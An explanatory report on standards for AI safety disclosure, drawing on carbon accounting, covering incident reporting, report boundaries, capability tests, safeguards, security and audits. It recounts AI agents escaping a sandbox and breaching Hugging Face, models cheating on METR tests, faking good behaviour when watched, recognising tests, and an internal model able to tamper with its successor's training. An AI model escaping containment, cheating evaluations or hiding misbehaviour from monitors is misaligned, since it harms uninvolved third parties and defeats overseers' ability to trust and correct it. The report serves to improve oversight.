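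Even if a report had been mandatory, California would have received only a date, a reason and a short description. It would not have learned how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether the company had seen warning signs before. Arnold and Llerena list these among the questions outside experts were asking. The answers affect how worried people should be, because an escape from a badly built sandbox is less alarming than an escape from a secure one.

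OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. On 2 August, about two weeks after the breach became public, the Commission gained its powers to request information and access models, according to the timetable on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu.

Developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information there about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach, argues that managing these risks depends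 on getting timely information to the right people. An exchange among developers would not necessarily have reached Hugging Face, the company under attack.

### Proposed repairs

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Two would extend the duty to report, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Three would make investigations possible: independent inquiries into serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Under the last two, governments would try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and developers would have to plan their fixes, show that they had made them and share the lessons.

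The proposal on tracing agents looks especially relevant. The public learned of the breach from the victim and learned five days later whose agent was responsible. It is unclear who could have connected the breach to OpenAI's agent if OpenAI had said nothing.

Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies adjust the reporting rules as they learn which events matter, and demand details after a serious event. They would lighten some duties, for example by letting a company that is still containing a breach send a brief notice first and a full report later. They warn against a duty that applies only when a company has done a risk assessment, because a company could avoid it by doing fewer assessments. California's quarterly summaries partly share this weakness, since developers must summarise "any assessment" they make. A developer's framework may commit it to making assessments, but the developer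 writes that framework itself.

The hardest part of the repair is deciding what counts as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that caused real harm or could have done so, and notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. By the paper's definition, the Hugging Face breach was more than a near miss, because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. California's threshold therefore excludes moderate harms as well as near misses.

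Under a very broad rule, a regulator would struggle to find the important reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and such a rule would require a report of every attempt. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an AI system gets into computers that its developer had no permission to use. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone first having to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

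## Deciding which companies, models and uses a report covers

One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. A reporting standard that covered only released models would have left it out, however good its tests were. A standard therefore needs to set a report's boundary, meaning which companies, models and uses it covers, before it sets the tests. In carbon accounting, companies have been choosing their own boundaries for 25 years.

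### Who counts the plant?

Companies A and B could count their shared power plant by equity share or by control, and the GHG Protocol recognises two kinds of control. A company has financial control if it can direct the plant's financial and operating policies for its own economic benefit, which is possible with less than half the shares. It has operational control if it has full authority to introduce its own operating policies there. Climate Leaders' *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, the EPA programme's adaptation of the standard, explains that both tests usually point to the same company, with oil and gas as a notable exception. Suppose one company owns 40% of a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes of CO2e a year and runs it, while its partner owns the other 60% and has financial control. Their Scope 1 figures are:

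| Counting method | 40% owner (tonnes) | 60% owner (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Operational control | 100,000 | 0 |
| Financial control | 0 | 100,000 |

Each owner can choose its own row, so together they may report as little as zero or as much as 200,000 tonnes. Emissions missing from that total can still appear under Scope 3. Deloitte's *Control Approach* notes that an owner without financial control counts its share of a joint venture's emissions there as an investment, but the 2004 standard makes Scope 3 reporting voluntary.

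There were good reasons to let companies choose between equity share and control. Climate Leaders says that equity share suits the view that whoever profits from an activity should answer for its emissions, and that it gives investors the fullest picture of future liabilities. Control works better for judging managers, who can only answer for what they can change, and it costs less because the company already has the plant's data. The drafters were also generally willing to leave options open, which probably contributed to the decision and which Green credits with lowering the stakes for participants. Climate Leaders accepted that double counting "may not matter" in voluntary reports if companies disclosed their method.

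Few people have measured how much the choice of boundary reduces comparability. *Methodology options in greenhouse gas accounting practices at an organizational level* (Smith, 2016) reports one case in which a different boundary changed the Scope 1 figure by 73%. Most companies would see a much smaller effect, since a company that wholly owns all its operations has the same boundary under every method.

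GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes to drop equity share, which only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP in 2023 used. The draft recommends financial control but lets companies use operational control if they explain their choice. One reason for keeping both is that the international, EU and SBTi rules built on the GHG Protocol differ on boundaries, and companies need to be able to comply with each. With both options available, both owners in the table could still report zero under Scope 1, although a proposed requirement would make them report their shares of the emissions under Scope 3. An AI standard that started with several options would also be hard to narrow to one if laws came to rely on them.

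### What brings a developer under the rules

Training compute is the easiest trigger to administer, because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, though. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is over the EU's limit and under California's.

Brundage and colleagues give computing power as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers now also get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage, and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers. A threshold based only on pre-training would count neither.

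Revenue shows whether a company can afford to report, but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A revenue threshold spares small companies, some of which might otherwise give up on launching a product. But a well-funded laboratory with few customers could build one of the world's most capable models and, under the state laws, have to disclose only basic facts about it to the public.

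Capability, which Brundage and colleagues use for their one-year cutoff, is the criterion closest to the actual risk. However, a developer can't know whether such a rule covers it until it has tested its model, and someone has to choose the tests. If progress slowed, this year's best score would be only slightly above last year's, and few systems might qualify. A model trained on specialised biological data could also be dangerous while scoring badly on general tests.

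Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could have several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular dangers, and apply when any one of them is met. Compute could be another threshold, because it gives the earliest warning. Revenue seems better suited to deciding how much a developer must report than whether it reports at all. Someone needs the power to change the thresholds quickly.

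### A model, a system or the whole company

A report on a single model is the easiest kind to compare, since outsiders can name the model and often test it themselves. A report can also cover the whole system, including everything around the model, such as its filters, instructions and the tools it can use. The system is closer to what people encounter, but it changes more often.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a finding can be correct about one part and misleading about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

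- An auditor checks the flagship product and misses a riskier version made for one customer or for internal research.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the tests, so the results no longer describe the product in use.
- Each part looks safe alone, but the assembled system isn't. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together.
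- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters.

They would therefore have auditors examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. A hardware inventory could reveal a large training run or internal deployment that the company had not mentioned. Examining governance shows who makes safety decisions and what pressures they face, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

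Brundage and colleagues concede that a company-wide view is hard to achieve, that deeper audits cost more, and that nobody yet has a standard method for combining the evidence into one picture of a company's risk. It is also unclear what "the company as a whole" includes, so two auditors could examine quite different things and both say they had covered it.

In carbon reporting, the EPA's figures for single plants are easier to compare than company totals, but power companies shifted emissions to plants that didn't have to report. An AI safety standard could require developers to list all their models and main uses, but to report in detail only on the riskiest. The list would make omissions visible without requiring developers to test every minor variant.

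### When a report falls due

The risk from a model may begin before its release, though release is a convenient time to report because everyone can see when it happens. IAPS notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During internal use, staff may use versions without safety filters, and the model may have access to code and training systems that customers' copies could not reach.

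The IAPS guide to reporting on internal use covers two threats. A model might do harm on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with it. For each threat, the developer has to argue from evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | tests of research, hacking and concealment skills | behaviour when it seems to be unmonitored | its permissions, and how often monitors catch bad behaviour |
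| Insider | how much more the model helps than public ones do | staff vetting and security violations | who can reach the weights or unfiltered versions |

IAPS expects that as models become more capable, arguments that they lack the means to cause harm will be the first to fail. It expects motive to matter most in the long run, but motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

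An internal system falls under the guide if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Adding one tool or editing the system's instructions would not normally bring it under the guide. The developer has 14 days to submit an update if a change undermines its earlier argument for safety. It also reports every quarter, in case many small changes have added up.

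This test saves work, but its baseline can change. A developer could remove an internal model from the guide's coverage by releasing an equally risky one. The developer also has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, so the requirement weakens as public models become more dangerous. IAPS partly fixes this by asking for at least a brief report on any model above California's compute limit.

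IAPS designed the guide so that one report would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The two states' laws explicitly cover internal use but leave the contents of the reports largely open. The EU's AI Act isn't explicit about whether internal use counts, but the Code of Practice defines "use" to include the developer's own. Developers following the Code also report how a model has helped to develop or oversee other models. Under the guide, companies can describe model misbehaviour in a public summary, but they report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because that information could help a thief.

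The guide is presented as a harmonised standard but works more like a detailed disclosure framework. It lists useful evidence without specifying which tests to use, and developers may leave items out if they explain why. So two developers could follow it faithfully and still produce reports that are hard to compare. It also asks developers to put their full test methods in a technical annex, which would at least let a regulator see where the methods differ.

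### Models that others change, host or build on

Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one by training it further or adding major features such as tools. Hosting a service where customers fine-tune models doesn't make a company the developer of the fine-tuned models.

This puts the duty on whoever changed the model and knows what changed. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without adding capability, so a customer could make a model more dangerous without counting as a developer. The customer may also be far too small for the state laws to require a full report.

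The alternative is to make the original developer report on every version descended from its model. The developer has the most influence, since improving the original can benefit many products built on it. But it often can't see what happens on a customer's servers, and once it has published a model's weights, it may not know who is using them.

The original developer could report what fine-tuning it allows, how well its safeguards still work after typical fine-tuning, and what it requires of companies that host the model. Whoever modifies the model could report the changes. Climate Leaders mentions that partners in a joint operation may sign contracts assigning responsibility for the operation's emissions. A fine-tuning or hosting contract could similarly specify who runs the safety tests and who publishes the results.

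A report could have three parts, like the three scopes in carbon accounting. The first would cover the developer's own use of its models, the second its direct customers' use, and the third all use further downstream. The developer has full records of its own use, can monitor much of what direct customers do, and can only estimate the rest, so readers would know how much precision to expect from each part.

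AI safety has no unit like carbon accounting's tonne, so nobody can say whether the risk of sabotage by an internal model is larger than the risk of misuse by a customer's customer. Companies could also put awkward items in the downstream part. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), members of the group revising the standard worry that emissions moved into Scope 3 will receive less scrutiny. The division would be most useful as a checklist that requires an entry under each heading, even if the entry is "unknown".

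### One developer, two boundaries

A hypothetical developer, Tern, has released one model to the public. Its staff use a stronger model internally, which runs with the filters off and is allowed to edit Tern's training code. A small partner has fine-tuned the released model for laboratory work and sells access to that version from its own servers. Someone gives all three models the same 100 dangerous requests.

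| Model | Requests refused | Boundary: models outsiders can use | Boundary: models Tern runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 97 | included | included |
| Stronger internal model | 10 | left out | included |
| Partner's version | 60 | included | left out |

If Tern reports only on models that outsiders can use, its report will leave out the internal model. Readers would not learn that the model could tamper with the training of its successor, that an employee could use it to plan a cyberattack, or that a thief could copy it.

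If Tern reports only on the models it runs, its report leaves out the partner's version and the 40 dangerous requests that version didn't refuse. The partner may be too small to have to report them itself.

Either report would be accurate, and both would show the reassuring 97. But if a rival chose the other boundary, its report would cover different risks, and a reader could not fairly rank the two companies. A standard should require reports to cover all three models. Tern would then need a contractual right to test its partner's version or see the partner's results.

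### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

Some faults are visible in a draft before anyone has used it:

- A company can shrink its report without changing what it does. One member of the GHG Protocol group pointed out that a company could lower its Scope 1 and 2 figures by leasing equipment instead of owning it. The group had three options for leased assets, and its 42 voting members split 13, 9 and 12, with 8 abstaining. A developer might try something similar by moving an internal model to a subsidiary or a partner.
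- Two companies can both follow the rules and both report nothing, like the owners of the plant.
- Companies can apply exclusions before they have drawn the boundary. A member of the group warned that this could create a loophole in the carbon standard, and GHG Protocol's staff replied that the boundary has to come first. In AI, a developer should have to list a model before it can argue that the model is too minor to report on in detail.
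- The duty depends on the company's own opinion. California's requirement to review safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" has this weakness, because the law leaves the developer to decide what is extensive. A number of users or a list of permissions would be easier to audit.
- The report doesn't say what it leaves out. Tern could publish the 97 and never mention that it has two other models to account for.

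## Deciding what to measure when risk has no common unit

Once Tern has listed its three models, it needs something to report about each. It has no unit comparable to the tonne of CO2e. But that unit is more of a convention than it looks, and understanding how it works can help anyone who has to report without one.

### The calculation behind a tonne of CO2e

For most sources of emissions, a company multiplies three numbers:

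activity × emission factor × global warming potential = tonnes of CO2e

The activity is something the company can count, such as litres of diesel or megawatt-hours of electricity. The emission factor is the average amount of gas released per unit of activity. The global warming potential converts that gas into CO2e. It is the heat a tonne of the gas traps divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period, so carbon dioxide has a warming potential of 1.

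Suppose a factory uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Carbon dioxide has a warming potential of 1, so the electricity adds 10,000 × 0.4 × 1 = 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The factory's pipes also leak 10 tonnes of methane, which has a warming potential of 28. The leak adds 10 × 28 = 280 tonnes, for a total of 4,280 tonnes.

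Methane's warming potential of 28 depends partly on the period chosen, because methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly breaks down within a few decades. Scientists have also revised warming potential values.

| Source of the methane value | Period | Warming potential | The leak counts as (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate science panel, 1996 | 100 years | 21 | 210 |
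| Same panel, 2013 | 100 years | 28 | 280 |
| Same panel, 2021 | 20 years | about 80 | about 800 |

The factory leaks the same gas in every row. Nothing in physics makes 100 years the right period, and a reader worried about the next two decades could reasonably prefer the last row.

Countries settled the matter by agreement. GHG Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* explains that the Kyoto Protocol fixed the 1996 values so that targets would not change while countries were trying to meet them. The panel has since revised its values four times, so several sets are in use. Parties to the Paris Agreement start from the 2013 values. The group revising the GHG Protocol had not decided by March 2026 how to treat the 20-year value or methane from fossil and non-fossil sources, according to minutes published by GHG Protocol (2026).

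Most inventories are also estimates. Climate Leaders told companies that greenhouse gases are rarely measured directly and that the usual method is to apply published emission factors. The factory's 0.4, for example, is an average for the whole grid. *A Closer Look at the GHG Protocol* lists four areas where companies rely heavily on estimates and judgement: boundaries, emission factors, warming potentials and Scope 3.

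CO2e is still useful because companies mostly follow the same conventions and readers can partly undo them. The GHG Protocol requires companies to report Scope 1 emissions gas by gas, so a reader who prefers the 20-year value can multiply the 10 tonnes of methane by 80. For Scope 3, companies only have to report the CO2e total. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 3, Meeting #13* (2026), 57% of 14 revision group members polled wanted to keep it that way. In another poll, 73% of 15 members favoured sorting data into just two classes, primary and secondary, which roughly separates a company's own data from averages and other outside figures. AI developers could adopt both practices by publishing the parts before any total and labelling each figure as measured or estimated.

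### Capability test scores

Many of the numbers in model reports are scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or fixing a failed virology experiment. Each score describes one system tested under one procedure. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the work plan of an international group that wants to make biological tests comparable, lists the parts of the system and procedure that can change the score. The system includes the model, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and settings such as how long the model reasons before answering. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring, the baseline and the resources testers have to get the model's best performance. Evaluators don't always report whether they set reasoning effort to "high" or "max".

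The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of tries. The chance that it fails ten independent tries is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. One developer could report 30% and another 97% for the same model and task.

A benchmark averages over many tasks, which makes a bare 30% harder still to interpret. Here are three imaginary models:

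| | Score with one try per task | Score with ten tries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model X solves every task in 30% of tries | 30% | 97% |
| Model Y always solves 3 tasks in 10 and never solves the rest | 30% | 30% |
| Model Z solves every task in 10% of tries | 10% | 65% |

X and Y look identical if testers allow one try, but an attacker who kept trying would get nearly everything from X and nothing more from Y. Z has the lowest score in the first column, but it looks more dangerous than Y if Z's developer reports the score for ten tries and Y's developer reports the score for one.

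Which column matters depends on whether the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. A hacker usually can, so ten tries are realistic. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

A developer that wants a low score can allow few tries and no tools, or leave the model's refusals on and count each refusal as a failure. It can also hide improvement by picking a format so easy that older models already score about as high as the test allows. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, wrote a virology test with two formats. In the easier one, a model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the harder one, a model has to pick every correct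 answer, and SecureBio later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the report came out.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which no choice of format will fix.

Even a well-run test measures capability, not risk. NTI argues that to infer risk, an evaluator has to specify who the attacker is and how the harm would come about, then show that the model removes an obstacle to it. A high score on biology questions may mean little if attackers can't get the materials or lack the laboratory skills. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight developers and found that models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks, but that the implications for real danger were uncertain. Uplift studies come closer to measuring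 risk because they compare how well people do a task with and without the model, but their results depend on who takes part, and a small study can miss a real effect.

Two companies' scores are comparable if both ran the same test under the same conditions. If they ran different tests, full reporting will show how the tests differ, but NTI warns that reporting can't establish that they measure the same thing.

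### What evaluators state under STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting capability tests, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- What danger the test is about, which scores would rule that danger in or out, and an example question.
- How many questions there are and of what type, who wrote the answer key, and whether people or a model did the grading.
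- Which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance, including tools, prompts and the number of tries.
- The average or best score, its margin of uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.
- How people scored on the same test and who they were, or why the report has no human comparison.
- What the developer concluded, what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

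The paper illustrates the third and fourth groups with a hypothetical model. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. It scores 63.7% when it also has more time and computing resources and evaluators keep the best of five answers.

Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point.

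STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could run a useless test and still meet the standard, as long as the report let outsiders see that the test was useless. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, checked three reports from spring 2025 against it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to check. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were at best partly met, and no report met the other 7. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

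Companies could easily close some gaps in their reports by copying one another's practices. For the virology test, the Gemini report gave margins of uncertainty but omitted human scores, which the other two reports included without margins. Google's chart showed only that Gemini beat its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more, though one of these comparisons is imperfect because the people took the harder version of the virology test.

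Other gaps seem more deliberate. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have worried about helping attackers or giving away trade secrets. The three reports predate STREAM, so they are poor evidence of what developers do now. They were also among the most detailed of their time, so they probably made the industry's reporting look better than it was.

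An evaluator can state the basic conditions of a test in a few lines. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio did so by reporting that it had tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

### Thresholds, safeguards and security

A developer can report its test results only as whether a model has crossed a threshold. This tells readers which precautions the developer must now take, but not whether a model below the threshold is close to it. A developer can game the measure by setting the threshold high, wording it vaguely, or deciding which scores count after seeing them. The measure can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. If two developers get identical results that don't rule out a capability, the careful one may treat the threshold as crossed while the careless one doesn't, which makes the careful developer's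 model look more dangerous.

Comparing thresholds between companies is harder still, since even Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons differ. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* found that developers often leave their reasons for a threshold implicit and don't tie it to how likely or severe the harm would be. So even within one company, crossing the biological weapons threshold may mean more or less risk than crossing the cyberattack threshold.

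Safeguards matter more once a model can do dangerous things. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the safeguard claims of four developers, all of which accepted that their strongest models might be dangerous in biology. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were.

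Measuring a safeguard requires counting both the dangerous requests a system refuses and the harmless ones it answers, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark counts both for biology requests. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals of dangerous requests by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% in the three months it took to finish the evaluation and write the paper. Google had added refusals to the service through which software reaches the model, and the model did not answer fewer harmless requests as a result. The change was good for safety, but anyone relying on the older figure would have been wrong about the system.

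Attackers also disguise their requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a system's share of safe responses falls when known tricks are applied to dangerous requests. The exact set of tricks is secret, partly so that developers can't tune their systems to it. Across eight openly available systems, the tricks raised the share of unsafe responses from about 11% to 19%. The size of the fall can mislead if reported alone. A system that drops from 99% safe to 90% has fallen further than one that drops from 60% to 55%, but it is still much safer.

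Shared tests could probably make safeguard figures comparable sooner than most other measures, because outsiders can send the same requests to every public system. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends such tests and asks developers to report separately for each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Developers would also report how a model performs once someone has got past its safeguards. The paper also outlines combined "safeguard levels", but notes that today's tests mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

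Security against theft of a model's weights needs a separate measure. RAND, a research organisation, has proposed five security levels based on the kind of attacker a developer has prepared for, from amateurs to the most capable state hackers. A developer can inflate its level by citing written policies, by leaving out attackers who are hard to stop, such as its own staff, or by assessing only its main servers and not a partner's copy of the weights. Two companies' levels are comparable only if both use the same scale and equally skilled testers have tried to break into each. An absence of known thefts is weak evidence of security, because a skilled thief may leave no trace.

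### Incidents and probabilities

Incident counts record what models did in practice, not just in tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended limits and by what it did to avoid detection. METR collected the incidents from system cards, private reports by companies and its own tests, so the collection shows what can happen but can't be used to calculate any one developer's incident rate.

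Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report favors those that monitor less. Suppose agents at two developers each misbehave in 100 out of a million sessions. One developer monitors every session and reports 100 incidents. The other monitors one session in ten and reports 10. A standard can reduce the problem by requiring developers to state how many sessions they monitored, but it can't reveal what the monitors missed. The count also depends on the definition of an incident, and the one in the state laws leaves out a great deal.

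Training is a less obvious way to game the count. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, one of the questions for analysts is whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A developer could train a model until the visible misbehaviour stops, but the model might still misbehave in ways the developer can't see.

The estimated probability of catastrophe is AI's closest equivalent to CO2e, because it could put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on one scale. The arithmetic also looks similar. Suppose 20 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards fail for 5% of them, and the help leads to a disaster in 0.1% of those cases. The chance of disaster each year is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

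If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could lie anywhere between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 37. Anyone can check the chemistry behind an emission factor for coal by burning some, but there is no similar test for the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A developer could therefore lower its estimate by making each assumption slightly more favorable, and outsiders could not show that the estimate was wrong. Estimates from two companies are comparable only if both assume the same attackers, period and baseline. It might work better for one outside panel to produce the estimates for every developer. The panel could still rank the developers sensibly even if its numbers were badly wrong.

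### Is it too early to standardise?

With measures this weak, it is tempting to wait. O'Reilly, who wants mandatory disclosure, wrote at the start of the AI Disclosures Project that it was "too early to establish the standards themselves". The case for waiting has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to measure AI risk well.
2. Once a standard names a measure, companies and researchers will work towards it and neglect better ones.
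3. AI changes faster than anyone can revise a standard.
4. A bad measure is worse than none, because it reassures people who should be worried.

Measurement is clearly immature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field has "virtually no established standards of best practice". But a standard can set how developers report before it sets what they measure, as STREAM does by leaving the choice of test open. There also seems to be more agreement about reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation and found that they raised problems with communication and reporting much more often than problems with running the tests. O'Reilly proposed starting with the measures companies already use to run their systems, and the project later noted that many companies keep internal logs and dashboards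 that outsiders could build on.

There is also evidence for the worry that measures become targets. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses research arguing that several approaches to machine learning faded after about 2014 partly because the popular benchmarks favoured deep learning. Researchers who needed a top score had little reason to try anything else. One remedy is to require several measures because, as *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out, a single score can hide separate qualities. Another is to have developers report processes as well as outcomes: who ran the tests, how long they had and what they chose not to test. Descriptions of process easily turn into boilerplate, so the questions have to be specific. Instead of asking how a test was developed, McCaslin and colleagues asked, for example, whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key.

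The usual standards bodies are too slow for AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* notes that ISO reviews its standards every five years, by which time today's tests will be useless. In carbon accounting, the formula has stayed the same while scientists revised the warming potentials that go into it. An AI standard could likewise have lasting rules about what to report and a separate list of approved tests, each with an expiry date. A test might lapse after a year, or sooner if the leading models all came close to full marks. To keep results comparable over time, developers could run each new test on an older model as well, much as companies recalculate their base-year emissions after a major change of method. The body that keeps the list would need enough staff to replace tests as they expire, or the list would empty.

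*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) answers similar objections about research into how models work internally. It argues that guidelines for general approaches are likely to outlast particular techniques, and warns that if researchers wait, the field may become too varied to organise. This warning applies at least as well to developers, who become more attached to their own tests and thresholds with each report.

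False reassurance is the most serious of the four worries. Carbon reporting has produced it, for example when a company buys certificates and reports no emissions from its electricity. But developers already publish scores, and three states and the EU have rules that require reports. If standard-setters wait, readers will still get numbers, but without the conditions they need to interpret them. The argument for waiting is convincing for a single risk score or a pass mark, but much weaker for a rule requiring developers to state how they got the figures they already publish.

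### A minimum set of items

A first standard could ask for the following about each model that needs a detailed report:

| Item | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested, dates, and which safeguards were on | which system the results describe | whether the developer has changed it since |
| Scores on shared capability tests, with one try and with ten, and a human comparison | what the model can do when testers try hard | whether a real attacker could do harm with it |
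| The results that would have changed the conclusion, written down before testing | whether the developer moved its threshold afterwards | whether the threshold was in the right place |
| Share of dangerous requests refused and harmless ones answered, with and without known tricks, for each way of offering the model | how well the safeguards hold against familiar attacks | how they would do against new ones |
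| Kinds of attacker the security should stop, and the result of an outside break-in test | how hard the weights are to steal | whether someone has already stolen them |
| Incidents by severity, with the number of sessions monitored | how often the developer caught its models misbehaving | what the monitors missed |
| Estimated chance of severe harm, as a range with its assumptions | what the developer believes and why | how large the risk is |
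| Who did the testing, how long they had, and what they left out | how much effort lies behind the other items | whether the effort was enough |

The developer would mark every figure as measured or estimated and give the date after which readers should stop relying on it. The first four items and the last could be compulsory from the start, since evaluators already know how to produce them. For the first year or two, developers could use their own format for security, incidents and probabilities, as long as they reported all three.

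The shared tests would need protection from developers who train on them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests and reports only overall scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to work on. Some details would also have to stay out of the public version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure. A standard could adapt these tiers so that developers don't each decide what is too dangerous to publish.

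Tern's safeguard item would report, alongside the released model's 97 refusals, how many of the 100 requests the model still refused after someone disguised them and how many harmless questions it refused. It would give the same figures for the internal model and the partner's version.

The standard should report each item separately, without a combined total. A total would need weights, such as how many points of safeguard strength make up for one level of security, and nobody has a good basis for choosing them. Readers who want a ranking can apply their own weights to the separate figures, just as they can recalculate the warming effect of the factory's methane over 20 years.

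## Having the reports audited

Tern could fill in every item on that list and still mislead its readers, by accident or on purpose. Companies that report emissions face the same doubt, so many pay for assurance, an independent checker's formal conclusion on the report. Carbon verifiers have a settled procedure for reaching that conclusion, but AI evaluators are still working theirs out. METR tried some of it at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and published the results.

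### How a carbon audit works

Suppose a food company reports 100,000 tonnes of CO2e from 200 sites and hires a verifier to check the total. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The company and the verifier agree on the criteria, meaning the rules that the report should follow. They might choose the GHG Protocol, with operational control as the boundary.
2. The verifier sets a materiality level, the size of error that would matter to a reader. A common choice is 5% of the total.
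3. The verifier decides which evidence to sample. It can't visit 200 sites, so it picks the largest, the ones most likely to contain mistakes, and a few at random.
4. It tests the sample by comparing fuel bills and meter readings with the reported figures and repeating the calculations. The company usually corrects any errors that turn up.
5. It adds up the errors that remain, compares them with the materiality level and writes its conclusion.

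At 5% materiality, the food company would pass with an error of 4,000 tonnes and fail with one of 6,000. It would also fail with three errors of 2,000 tonnes in the same direction. A smaller error can still be material, for example if leaving out 1,000 tonnes let the company say it had met a target it had missed.

Verifiers sell two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for oddities, such as a site whose emissions halved while its output grew. They state that nothing they saw suggests a material error. For reasonable assurance, they test much more and state positively that the total is fair. If ten of the food company's 200 sites have faulty records, a verifier who checks 20 sites at random has about a 34% chance of missing all ten, while one who checks 60 has less than a 3% chance.

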